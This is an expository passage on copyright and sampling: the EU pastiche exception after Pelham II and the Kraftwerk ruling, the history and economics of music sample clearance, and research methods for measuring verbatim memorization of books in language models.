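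### How far the ruling frees samplers

Many commentators read *Pelham II* as a victory for artists. A text in Groove (2026) favourable to Pelham's side welcomed the finding that the concept of pastiche covers sampling in principle. More sceptical readers pointed to the dialogue requirement. Rosati noted that the judges had not provided the defence for nearly every creative reuse that some lawyers had hoped for. Wolters Kluwer's commentary found "dialogue" so open-ended that national courts would have to settle its meaning case by case. It predicted that the ruling would strengthen some samplers' position in licence negotiations but not replace the licences, partly because distributors normally require musicians to confirm that they hold all the necessary rights.

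The Federal Court applied the new test on 3 September 2026 and dismissed Hütter's appeal. According to *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit* (Fiedler, 2026), the judges regarded the sample as a reproduction that interfered with Kraftwerk's rights but excused it as a pastiche. They relied on the Hamburg court's findings that the song engages artistically with the rhythm, places it in a different genre and leaves it recognisable despite changes in tempo and metre. Under the official headnotes, reproduced in *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026), a rightholder normally cannot use unfair competition law to stop a copy that copyright law permits.

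The ruling covers only the period since 7 June 2021. Kraftwerk won for the years from 2002 to 2021, so the same two-second sample went from infringing to lawful on that date, only because the law on artistic purpose had changed. The position on damages is less clear. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*, quotes Hütter's side as saying that Pelham must pay damages, while Preiss (2026), in *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling*, reported that a decision on damages for the earlier years was still due before the end of 2026.

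The September ruling weakens part of the sceptical reading, because proving a dialogue turned out to be easier than the sceptics had expected. The German music industry association BVMI, which represents record companies, read the ruling the same way. It complained that if moving a recognisable sample into another genre and a new musical setting is enough, nobody can tell which commercial samples still need a licence. Its chairman, Florian Drücke, said that the limits of artistic freedom also mattered because of generative AI. Pelham's lawyer, Andreas Walter, thought the ruling had brought legal certainty. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but the BVMI identified a real problem. Hip-hop producers have always sampled funk, jazz and rock, so a change of genre would excuse a large share of the samples that companies now license. However, the Federal Court was reviewing one lower court's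 findings of fact, and another court could demand more. Even a producer with a good legal argument may still be unable to release a track through a distributor without the paperwork.

### A recognisable fragment that comments on nothing

The hardest cases for these rules involve a producer or writer who takes a recognisable piece because it is good, without commenting on its source. *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reads *Pelham II* as excluding such uses from the pastiche exception. On its account, merely repeating part of a recording without evident creative interaction does not qualify, and the user needs a licence.

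A Frankfurt appeal court decided such a case on 1 October 2026, four weeks after the Kraftwerk ruling. According to Pfitzer (2026), *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, a woman wrote lyrics about her own life, and her partner used the AI music generator Suno to turn them into a song. About three months after its release, another artist released two versions of a song containing substantial parts of the lyrics. This artist had asked for the rights and been refused, as The Decoder's *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright* reports. In court, she argued that a machine had written the text and that her own song was in any case a pastiche.

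The judges rejected both arguments. They accepted that the woman had written the first draft herself, and much of it survived in the copy. Following *Infopaq*, they held that copying a comparatively small part of a text is enough to infringe if that part expresses the author's own creation. On pastiche, they found that the defendant had not explained where or how her song entered into a dialogue with the lyrics. Comparing the two texts showed only that they matched. According to *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander* (Schlinger, 2026), the court thought the lack of dialogue was obvious. The decision is limited as a precedent because these were urgent proceedings with a lower standard of proof.

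The Frankfurt case was fairly easy because the copied words served the same purpose in both songs. A recognisable version of the "Vogue" horns would be harder to judge. If Shep Pettibone had left the sound of "Love Break" clearly audible, he could have argued that his 1990 dance track was a tribute to the disco of a decade earlier. A judge who found the change of genre in "Nur mir" sufficient might agree, but a stricter judge would say that Pettibone simply wanted horns. The definition does not settle which judge is right, and the length of the sample could not settle it either.

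An earlier German case may be the closest comparison for chatbot text. In August 2025 an appeal court in Nuremberg considered a teaching guide that reprinted passages from a novel for young people. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern's *Urheberrechtsverletzung wegen Zitate in Lehrerhandreichung zu einem Jugendroman* (2025), neither the quotation exception nor the pastiche exception covered the passages. The guide's publisher could not rely on the discussion the book was meant to start, because the pupils would be the ones discussing it. Plot summaries and character descriptions in the guide author's own words were lawful.

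The same reasoning would count against a chatbot that prints a song's lyrics in answer to a simple request, as in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025). The user might later write an essay about the lyrics, but the output would contain only the lyrics. If the user asked for a new song that answers the old one and borrows a recognisable line, the output might contain a dialogue with the original, and the company or user would at least have a basis for arguing pastiche. The *GEMA* ruling came before *Pelham II*, and neither the EU Court nor the Federal Court has yet applied the pastiche test to model-generated text.

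## How the music business built a system of sample clearance

Few producers test these rules in court. They or their record companies usually get permission from every rightholder, and pay for it, before releasing a track. The industry calls this process clearance. American labels made clearance a condition of release in the early 1990s, more than a decade before *Bridgeport*, and the practice has continued since the Ninth Circuit rejected that ruling.

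### Practice before 1991

Many hip-hop producers of the late 1980s sampled records without permission. *Creative License* (McLeod, DiCola and colleagues, 2011) calls the years from about 1987 to 1992 the golden age of sampling. The rapper KRS-One admitted that his group, Boogie Down Productions, had cleared nothing on its 1987 album *Criminal Minded*, which samples the rock band AC/DC. Public Enemy's producers searched thousands of records to find perhaps five good pieces, and the group's frontman, Chuck D, counts 45 to 50 sampled voices in the opening track of *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990). The Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) probably contains between 100 and 300 samples, but nobody has found paperwork showing the exact number.

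Owners who noticed a sample usually asked for money afterwards. Erick Sermon of the duo EPMD recalled that Eric Clapton wanted $10,000 and the funk musician Roger Troutman $5,000, and that the duo paid. *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*, by the law firm McPherson LLP, reports that most early sample licences cost a single fee of $500 to $1,000. Samples in hits cost more. *Split Chords* (Badia, 2017) describes how Queen and David Bowie threatened to sue Vanilla Ice over the bass line of "Ice Ice Baby" and settled privately, while MC Hammer gave Rick James a songwriting credit, and with it a share of the royalties, for "U Can't Touch This".

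Some producers paid for permission. Mario Caldato Jr., an engineer on *Paul's Boutique*, said its makers spent more than $250,000 on clearances, and by 1991 Warner Bros. Records had a department for obtaining them. Clearance existed before any American court had ruled on sampling, but a label could release a record without it and deal with complaints later.

### Grand Upright v. Warner

In 1991 the rapper Biz Markie built his song "Alone Again" on a 20-second sample of Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". Biz Markie's lawyer sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, and asked for terms. O'Sullivan refused a licence. Cold Chillin' Records released the song in August on the album *I Need a Haircut*, and in November the company that owned O'Sullivan's copyrights sued the label, the rapper and Warner.

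Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy opened his opinion in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records* (1991) with "Thou shalt not steal". He barred further sales and referred the defendants to federal prosecutors. Since they admitted the copying, he thought the only question was who owned the copyrights. He considered their request for a licence the most persuasive evidence of ownership, because nobody would offer to pay for material that was free to use. The defendants also argued that everyone in rap copied in the same way, which Duffy dismissed in a footnote. Three years later, in *Campbell*, the Supreme Court refused to hold a similar request against 2 Live Crew, since a person may ask for a licence simply to avoid a lawsuit.

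Duffy's 1991 opinion did not discuss trivial copying, substantial similarity or fair use. Twenty easily recognised seconds of a hit would probably infringe under any of the American tests, so the ruling gave little guidance on a two-second guitar riff or a single horn hit. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised Duffy for creating a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent. Mark Kemp blames a "culture of fear" in the industry on Duffy's failure to say how much sampling would be allowed. Bedi and Schuster (2023), in *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect*, attribute "Get a license or do not sample" to Duffy, but the Sixth Circuit wrote that sentence in 2005.

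Warner's losses explain much of the industry's reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Songwriter Wins Large Settlement in Rap Suit* (1992) reported that the company had to stop shipping the album after sending out nearly 200,000 copies. Warner then took out an advertisement in *Billboard* that asked shops to return unsold copies and warned them of civil and criminal consequences. Within two weeks of the ruling, it agreed to pay O'Sullivan a sum that people close to the case called substantial. One uncleared sample had taken the whole album off sale, and the referral to prosecutors put executives personally at risk.

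Menell writes in *Adapting Copyright for the Mashup Generation* that labels then refused to release new records until the samples were cleared. He adds that the major labels also had a commercial motive. They had come to see hip-hop as a way to earn money from their old recordings, and requiring a licence for every sample let them collect fees. Some musicians gained too, including Suzanne Vega, who earned significant new income when Public Enemy, Lil' Kim and dozens of others used her song "Tom's Diner".

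### How a clearance works

The artist's lawyer or a specialist clearance firm first has to find the owners. The recording usually belongs to a label and the composition to one or more publishers, and a song with several writers may have several publishers. Each owner can refuse, and a licence from one is of little use without the others. American law does not set a price or require owners to reply. By contrast, anyone may record a cover of a published song by paying a statutory fee.

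Most owners want to hear the new track before they decide whether to clear a sample. Menell, adapting a list from *Creative License*, lists the main points of negotiation: how much the artist took, how important the sample is to each song, how recognisable it is, whether it loops, how famous both artists are, and whether the owner finds the new song offensive.

Payment takes different forms for the two copyrights. McPherson LLP reports that labels typically want an advance of $5,000 to $10,000 and a royalty of 2 to 7 cents for each copy sold. Publishers generally take 15 to 50 per cent of the copyright in the new song. Fordham IPLJ's *If We Want Good Music We Need to Let People Sample Freely* (2023) puts the cost at $4,000 to $20,000 per sample, plus a portion of the royalties.

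The most complete price list comes from the licensing lawyer Whitney Broussard. McLeod and DiCola updated it using their interviews, and Menell reprints it. In each cell below, the first price is for the recording and the second is for the composition.

| Fame of the source | Small use | Moderate use | Extensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $500; composition not infringed | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% |
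| Medium | $2,500 or 1¢ a copy; $4,000 or 10% | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% |
| High | $5,000 or 2.5¢ a copy; 25% | $15,000 or 5¢ a copy; 40% | $25,000 or 10¢ a copy; 50% or co-ownership |

On the list, clearing the recording costs $50,000 for a famous source and $100,000 for a superstar. In both cases the publisher also takes the entire copyright in the new composition. These are estimates of plausible prices, and actual deals vary.

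Under this list, the price depends heavily on how much is copied, which did not matter under the Sixth Circuit's rule. A small piece of an obscure record may cost nothing. But the price depends just as much on fame, and no court would treat two seconds of a superstar's record as a larger taking than two seconds of an unknown one merely because the superstar's is worth more.

Suppose a rapper samples one record for a single. The record's label charges a $5,000 advance against a royalty of 5 cents a copy. The publisher takes 25 per cent of the new song's composition, which earns 10 cents a copy.

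- **200,000 copies sold:** The label earns $10,000, half of which it has already received as the advance. The composition earns $20,000, and the publisher's quarter is $5,000. The sample costs $15,000, or 7.5 cents a copy.
- **10,000 copies sold:** The label's royalty would be only $500, but it keeps the $5,000 advance. The publisher gets $250. The sample costs $5,250, or 52.5 cents a copy.
- **Four samples on the same terms:** The publishers together own the whole composition, and the rapper who wrote the words owns none of it. Adding a fifth sample is impossible unless some publisher accepts less.

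The advance is hardest to afford for artists who sell little, and the publishers' shares are the greatest burden on songs with many samples. Danny Rubin, who runs a clearance firm, told McLeod and colleagues that licensing a song with two or more samples had become impractical.

### Refusals, missing owners and layered samples

If one owner refuses, the artist has to remove the sample, which can ruin the song, or abandon the track, even if the other owners have agreed. Owners may not answer an early request because they want to hear the song first, but once the artist has built the song around the sample, they can demand more. *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014), which argues for letting musicians use short samples freely, adds that a late refusal can force a label to remaster an album or miss a release date.

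Labels learned to avoid some owners altogether. When De La Soul began work on *Stakes Is High* (1996), their record company went through a list of musicians the group should not sample. George Harrison was on it because he disliked rap, Serge Gainsbourg because his family was trying to gain control of his estate, and George Clinton because he was in litigation with Westbound Records.

When a producer can't find the owner of a recording, the effect is much the same as a refusal. Companies have often sold the rights in older recordings several times, and Willey points out that even a company that claims to own a recording may be unable to prove it. A producer can spend money on searches and still end up without a licence. Independent artists also rarely know anyone at the publishing companies, and a request from a stranger can take months.

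The number of owners grows when the sampled record itself contains samples. Willey reports that Jay-Z took less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice for "Takeover" (2001) and had to license every other element sampled in KRS-One's song, although none of them appears in "Takeover". McLeod, in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*, calls this a domino effect that will get worse as producers sample more recent music.

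"Takeover" also shows how cautious labels had become. Jay-Z's label got clearance from David Bowie because the rapper drew out the word "fame" the way Bowie had sung it in 1975. Jay-Z had not copied Bowie's recording, and a claim that he had infringed the composition by drawing out one word would have been very weak.

### What dense albums would have cost

For *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola interviewed more than 100 musicians, lawyers, managers and others, and estimated, sample by sample, what two golden-age albums would have cost to clear at later prices. Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on every copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys $7.87 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique*. Menell puts the total losses at about $6.8 million for Public Enemy, on estimated sales of 1.5 million copies, and about $19.8 million for the Beastie Boys, on estimated sales of 2.5 million.

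Since many publishers each claim a share of the same composition, these claims can add up to several times what the song earns. Menell calls this royalty stacking, a term from patent law for products that need licences from many patent owners. He thinks the totals understate the problem because they leave out lawyers' time, delays and the strong chance that some owners would have refused.

The estimate is also biased upward, because it applies full prices to samples that a producer would have negotiated down or dropped. No label would have suffered these losses. Caldato's figure of $250,000 for *Paul's Boutique*, spread over 2.5 million copies, comes to about 10 cents a copy, against the estimated loss of $7.87. Prices also depend on the law. Chuck D said that the individual sounds in Public Enemy's music were unrecognisable, and under the Ninth Circuit's later ruling many of them might have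 needed no licence. The calculation is therefore good evidence that nobody could make such albums by paying the going rate for each sample, but weaker evidence of what copyright law required their makers to pay.

In *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, Watson (2024) collected data on samples in hip-hop songs and measured how sampling changed after federal court decisions that strengthened owners' rights. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer samples per song, and new songs were about as likely to contain a sample as before. The most prominent artists cut back most, and producers drew on a narrower range of older music.

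A fall after a single date can have other causes, such as a change in taste or cheaper synthesisers. But the pattern fits a legal explanation, because famous artists are the most worth suing and the cost of clearance rises with each additional sample. Musicians' accounts also support this explanation. The Beastie Boys used far fewer samples on *Check Your Head* (1992), and Money Mark, who played keyboards on it, had heard that their accountant told them they could not make money with so many samples.

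The decline that Watson reports followed *Grand Upright*, not *Bridgeport*, and comparable evidence for the years around 2005 is scarce. If labels were already clearing samples as short as a single word, *Bridgeport* could have changed little in new major-label releases.

### Whether the older song gains

Owners who charge for samples might be turning away free advertising. The main evidence is *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (Schuster, Mitchell and Brown, 2019), which examined about 450 older songs sampled in hits on *Billboard*'s year-end charts from 2006 to 2015 and compared each older song's sales before and after the new one appeared. Sales rose far too consistently for the increase to be chance. The increase peaked eight weeks after the new song entered the chart. It was larger when the sample included lyrics, when the new song belonged to a different genre and, above all, when the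 sample ran through the whole track.

Schuster and colleagues conclude that music companies should offer free samples and that courts should often presume fair use. But being sampled earned an older song only about $1,264 more on average over twenty weeks. A label that charges a $5,000 advance earns roughly four times as much from the licence. Free sampling pays the owner only when the producer would otherwise have dropped the sample, which may be true of many unknown artists but not of chart stars. The study also covers only successful new songs, which are the most likely to lead listeners back to the original.

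An earlier study looked at Girl Talk, a performer who builds albums from hundreds of uncleared samples. According to RealClearPolicy's *Music Sampling Boosts Sales* (2013), the more than 350 songs sampled on one of his albums sold better in the year after its release. The result was significant at the 92.5 per cent level, below the 95 per cent that researchers conventionally require.

Bedi and Schuster tested listeners' opinions instead of sales. They played older songs that few people knew or felt strongly about to online participants, who rated them from one to five. Some participants, chosen at random, read that another artist had sampled the song, and some of them also read how the public had received the new track. Knowing about the sample made little or no difference to the ratings, but participants who read that the new track had flopped rated the original lower. The participants never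 heard the new tracks and bought nothing, so the size of any effect on sales is unknown. Schuster worked on all three studies, so independent work would make the findings more secure.

### Ways around clearance

Interpolation means re-performing a passage instead of sampling the recording, so the artist has to negotiate only with the publisher and not the label. For this reason, Dr. Dre and others hired musicians to replay grooves from well-known records. The method is older than digital sampling. The Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" (1979) used a replayed version of Chic's "Good Times", and the group had to change the songwriting credits after Chic's Nile Rodgers threatened to sue.

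In its argument about prices, the Sixth Circuit assumed that a replayed passage can replace a sample. Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, had already found that it could not. He said that a guitar on an old record carries the compression and equalisation of the original session, and a new one "hits more like a pillow than a piece of wood".

Sample libraries sell recordings made for reuse, with permission included in the price. They suit a producer who needs a drum hit, but not one who wants to sample a famous record. According to Brandes in *From Mozart to Hip-Hop*, George Clinton tried something in between by releasing a multi-volume set of sounds from his own work for samplers, with instructions for getting clearance.

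Tracklib, an online service, offers pre-cleared samples of existing recordings at standard prices. Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who has cleared samples for more than three decades, cited it in a 2026 op-ed as a way to simplify the process. Producers who use it don't have to search for rights holders, wait for permission or risk refusal. But its catalogue includes only recordings whose owners have agreed to take part, and producers still have to clear any other song in the ordinary way.

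Some musicians skip clearance and stay outside the main commercial channels, which leaves the musicians they sample unpaid. In 2004 the producer Danger Mouse combined Jay-Z's vocals with music from the Beatles' *White Album* and pressed 3,000 copies of the result, *The Grey Album*. He stopped distributing it when the copyright owners' lawyers wrote to him, but it spread online anyway. Menell argues that Girl Talk avoided the constraints Public Enemy faced by taking this route.

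### Mass lawsuits over old records

Clearance protected new releases, but shops were still selling thousands of older records with uncleared samples. Bridgeport Music owned compositions by George Clinton, and Westbound Records owned recordings of them. Brandes cites a tally of at least 180 recordings by more than 120 artists that sampled Clinton's bands, so the owners of this one catalogue had claims against a large part of hip-hop. In 2001 the two companies filed a complaint with nearly 500 counts, which led to the *Bridgeport* ruling.

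The two companies also sued over the title track of the Notorious B.I.G.'s *Ready to Die* (1994), which samples the Ohio Players. They won more than $4 million, although the Sixth Circuit later found the punitive damages excessive. The album went off sale until the label issued a version without the sample.

Others pursued old samples too. In 2006 the rock band the Knack sued over a guitar riff in Run-DMC's "It's Tricky", which had come out twenty years earlier, and named Apple's iTunes store and Amazon among the defendants. TufAmerica, which had bought the rights to lesser-known recordings, sued Jay-Z over a single "oh", and a New York judge dismissed the claim in 2014. Outside the Sixth Circuit, a defendant could beat a claim over a tiny sample but still had to pay lawyers to fight it.

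An artist who has licensed a sample can still face a claim if the licence is narrow. Kyambo Joshua, a manager who worked with Jay-Z's label, described a friend who granted sample licences that covered only albums. When a film or advertisement later used one of the songs, the friend could demand a second payment from a company that had assumed the sample was already cleared.

### A paid art form or a priced-out one

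Mannis-Gardner sees clearance as a success. She writes that people in the business regarded sampling as theft when she started in the early 1990s, and that a workable licensing system turned it into a recognised art form. She earns her living from that system, but Watson's data partly support her, since hip-hop artists were about as likely to use a sample after 1991 as before. Older musicians also began to receive regular payment for work that others had been sampling for free. Mark Volman of the Turtles, whose music De La Soul had sampled, welcomed Duffy's ruling and called sampling "a longer term for theft".

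McLeod and colleagues argue that no label could now release a new album like *Paul's Boutique* or *Fear of a Black Planet* through ordinary channels. Dean Garfield, a former lawyer for the recording industry, disagreed, saying that if one owner refuses, the artist can use a snippet from someone else who will clear it. That is a fair answer for a song built on one loop, but a collage of forty sounds requires forty willing owners, and their combined price exceeds the income from the record. Watson's finding of fewer samples per song, from a narrower range of music, supports the critics on this point.

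The claim that clearance favours large owners is harder to establish. Menell argues that experienced labels and publishers have great leverage over newcomers, and the fixed advance burdens small artists more. But the most aggressive litigants, Bridgeport and TufAmerica, were not major labels, and the majors pay for samples as well as selling them. The musicians on the sampled record often have little say because they have usually transferred their rights in the recording to a label, and their contracts set their share of the fee.

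### Court rulings and the industry's caution

*Grand Upright* was one trial judge's decision, binding on no other court, and it left the question of small samples open. Labels nonetheless applied it to samples of every size. They had little interest in testing the limits, even after *Campbell* confirmed in 1994 that a commercial song could be fair use and *Newton* excused the use of six seconds of a flute composition in 2004, because clearing a sample was cheaper and more predictable than winning a lawsuit. Caution explains why they cleared even fragments that no court had yet found infringing, but the sharp fall in sampling after 1991 suggests that it took a court order to make clearance compulsory.

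Sample clearance continued after the "Vogue" ruling, but this is ambiguous evidence that caution is its main cause. A label that releases a record nationally also sells it in Tennessee, where *Bridgeport* still applies, so one strict court can set the standard for the whole country. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also exempted only samples that an average audience would not recognise. Producers often pay for a sample because listeners will know it, and those samples would need a licence or a fair use defence in California too.

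Caution can also feed back into the law, according to an argument by the legal scholar James Gibson that Bedi and Schuster draw on. Cautious users buy licences they may not need, and courts then see an established market for such licences. An unlicensed use now appears to deprive the owner of licensing income, which counts against fair use and gives the next user even more reason to pay. Schuster and colleagues therefore argue that courts should not take the sample-licensing market at face value, because mistaken rulings and risk-averse companies created it. The de minimis test has no market factor, so this feedback does not affect it. In the "Vogue" case, twenty-five years of paid clearances had no bearing on whether an average audience would recognise the horns.

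## How memorization is defined and measured

Measuring how much of a work a language model reproduces requires both the amount of text and the probability that it appears, because a model may output a passage from a novel on one attempt and something different on the next. A record that contains a sample plays it every time, so lawyers in the music sampling cases could argue about the length and importance of a fixed sound.

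Since memorization means unusually high probability, researchers also have to decide how high is unusual, and compared with what.

### The probability of the next fifty tokens

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a work in the training data and splits them in half. The first fifty tokens go into the model as a prompt. The other fifty, about 37 words, are the text that the model has to reproduce. Older studies ran each prompt once, always picked the likeliest next token and recorded a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with the probability that the model outputs the passage exactly. It is the product of fifty token probabilities:

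P(passage) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage from a given prompt by running the real text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. This avoids running the prompt thousands of times. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the passages appeared about as often as the calculation predicted.

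The table shows what some of these probabilities mean in practice. The average per token, raised to the 50th power, gives the passage's probability.

| Probability of the exact passage | Average probability per token | Expected attempts per copy | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 91.2% | 100 | about 300 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 10 | 29 |
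| 50% | 98.6% | 2 | 5 |

The last two columns differ because results vary by chance. The chance of at least one copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single attempt produces the passage. If p is 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts produce at least one copy only about 63 per cent of the time.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is demanding because, even if the model were certain of every other token, no more than three of the passage's fifty tokens could have a probability as low as 10 per cent. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, no passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations.

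### Copies that simpler tests miss

Tests that always pick the most likely token undercount memorization, because one wrong token can change the rest of the passage. Hayes and colleagues traced one such failure in Pythia 12B, an openly available research model. The output matched the first 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the software picked a different one and the text diverged. If it had picked the correct token, the other thirteen would have followed, since each was then the most likely. The older test would record that the model had failed to reproduce the passage, although the model outputs it in full 16.2 per cent of the time when the software draws at random from the forty most likely tokens at each step.

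Requiring an exact match causes another undercount. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. A Llama model had a 14.3 per cent chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 71.6 per cent chance of reproducing it within five edits. Another passage fell below the 0.1 per cent threshold only because the model usually put a space after a dash.

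Checking every close variant is impossible, since replacing just two of the fifty tokens allows more than a trillion combinations. The researchers instead followed the twenty likeliest partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of those that ended close enough to the original. This misses some variants, so the results are minimums. They applied the different measures to the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and the same model, OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public:

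| Share of passages reproduced | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always picking the likeliest token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Counting any passage with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The broadest measure gives a rate more than four times that of the narrowest. It is also closer to the question a court would ask, because a copy can infringe without being identical. But no version of the test separates protected expression from facts and stock phrases, and none detects a close paraphrase or a borrowed plot, so the rate alone does not establish infringement or rule it out.

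### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A capable model can also output a real sentence that it never saw in training, if the sentence is predictable enough. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a claim of memorization therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have memorized. They illustrate this with an earlier method, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. The method works for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It works equally well for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training ended, so success with this method is not evidence of memorization.

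They then tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. When the model had to reproduce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The later passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so general predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With fifty tokens, the model completed only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 per cent, and the single passage responsible for that rate turned out to have been in the training data. Fifty tokens is thus a standard for proving that a model memorized something. It doesn't determine how many words must be copied to infringe copyright, which in *Infopaq* could be as few as eleven.

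For whole books, the researchers compared each title with a recent book by the same author. They paired Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training, and removed the newer book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" because the model had probably seen the poem. The probability of the most probable passage left in the newer book was the threshold that passages from the older book had to exceed to count as memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

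By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. A different comparison book might contain a more predictable sentence and so raise the threshold, but the results do not depend heavily on its exact value. When the threshold was raised a hundred-thousandfold, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeded it.

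Much of this text would never appear in practice. Producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for 95 per cent confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out exactly, and at least 18.7 per cent with small differences. The researchers therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and could also be produced in a realistic number of attempts. The measured share of the novel in the model can be 68.5 per cent or 12.3 per cent, depending on whether the measurement concerns the weights or the output.

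### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The earlier book study by Cooper and colleagues tested fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 titles from Books3. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the others deliberately, including works by authors suing Meta, popular books and obscure ones. For each book they took a 100-token window, calculated the probability of its last fifty tokens given the first fifty, moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book that lies inside at least one fifty-token passage whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

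The results varied widely between books and between models. In the table, the number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights, and each cell shows the coverage at the given probability or higher.

| Model | Book | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
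| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The coverage test supplies real text from the book in every prompt, so high coverage does not mean that a reader could get the book out of the model. The near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book came from a separate experiment, in which the software supplied only the opening words and then fed the model its own output. The copy was a 99.2 per cent match with the original, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitalisation or American spellings. Lemley and Cooper report that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence but failed on *Sandman Slim*.

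A low figure may also be due to a short prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The gains shrank as prompts grew longer, and the model still did not reproduce some parts of the novel. A company's report of low memorization is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear if the company tested only short prompts.

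### Average rates and single works

Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Suppose two models train on the same 200 books of 300 pages each. One memorizes a single book completely and nothing from the rest, while the other memorizes a page and a half of every book. Both have an average rate of 0.5 per cent, but one author could complain that the first model contains a whole novel, while 200 authors could each complain about a page and a half in the second.

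Copyright cases concern particular works, so a court would need the figure for the plaintiff's book. Defendants who cite a low average to show that memorization is a rare "bug" leave that figure out. Citing only the Harry Potter result would also mislead, because it is extreme. The study found coverage below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books, even in Llama 3.1 70B. Its proportions can't be projected onto all of Books3 either, because half of the sample was chosen deliberately.

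Published estimates put the share of training passages that models memorize at between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Lemley and Cooper point out that each estimate comes from a particular model, dataset and extraction method, and that changing any of these can change the figure substantially.

The variation also matters for class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many. A US court must find that the members' claims share common issues. Cooper and colleagues doubt that memorization claims can meet this requirement, because the amount memorized differs even between books by the same author, such as Coates.

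### What makes memorization more likely

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. The seven largest models in the book study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only a few widely copied quotations from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore memorize a famous passage from a book that its developer never copied. Repetition is probably also one reason models reproduce popular novels more readily than obscure ones. Developers can reduce it somewhat by removing duplicates before training.

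Larger models generally memorize more. In the near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 535 in the 13-billion version and 4,324 in the 70-billion version. The number of passages that exact-match tests missed but tests allowing small edits caught also rose, from 76 in the smallest version to 1,606 in the largest.

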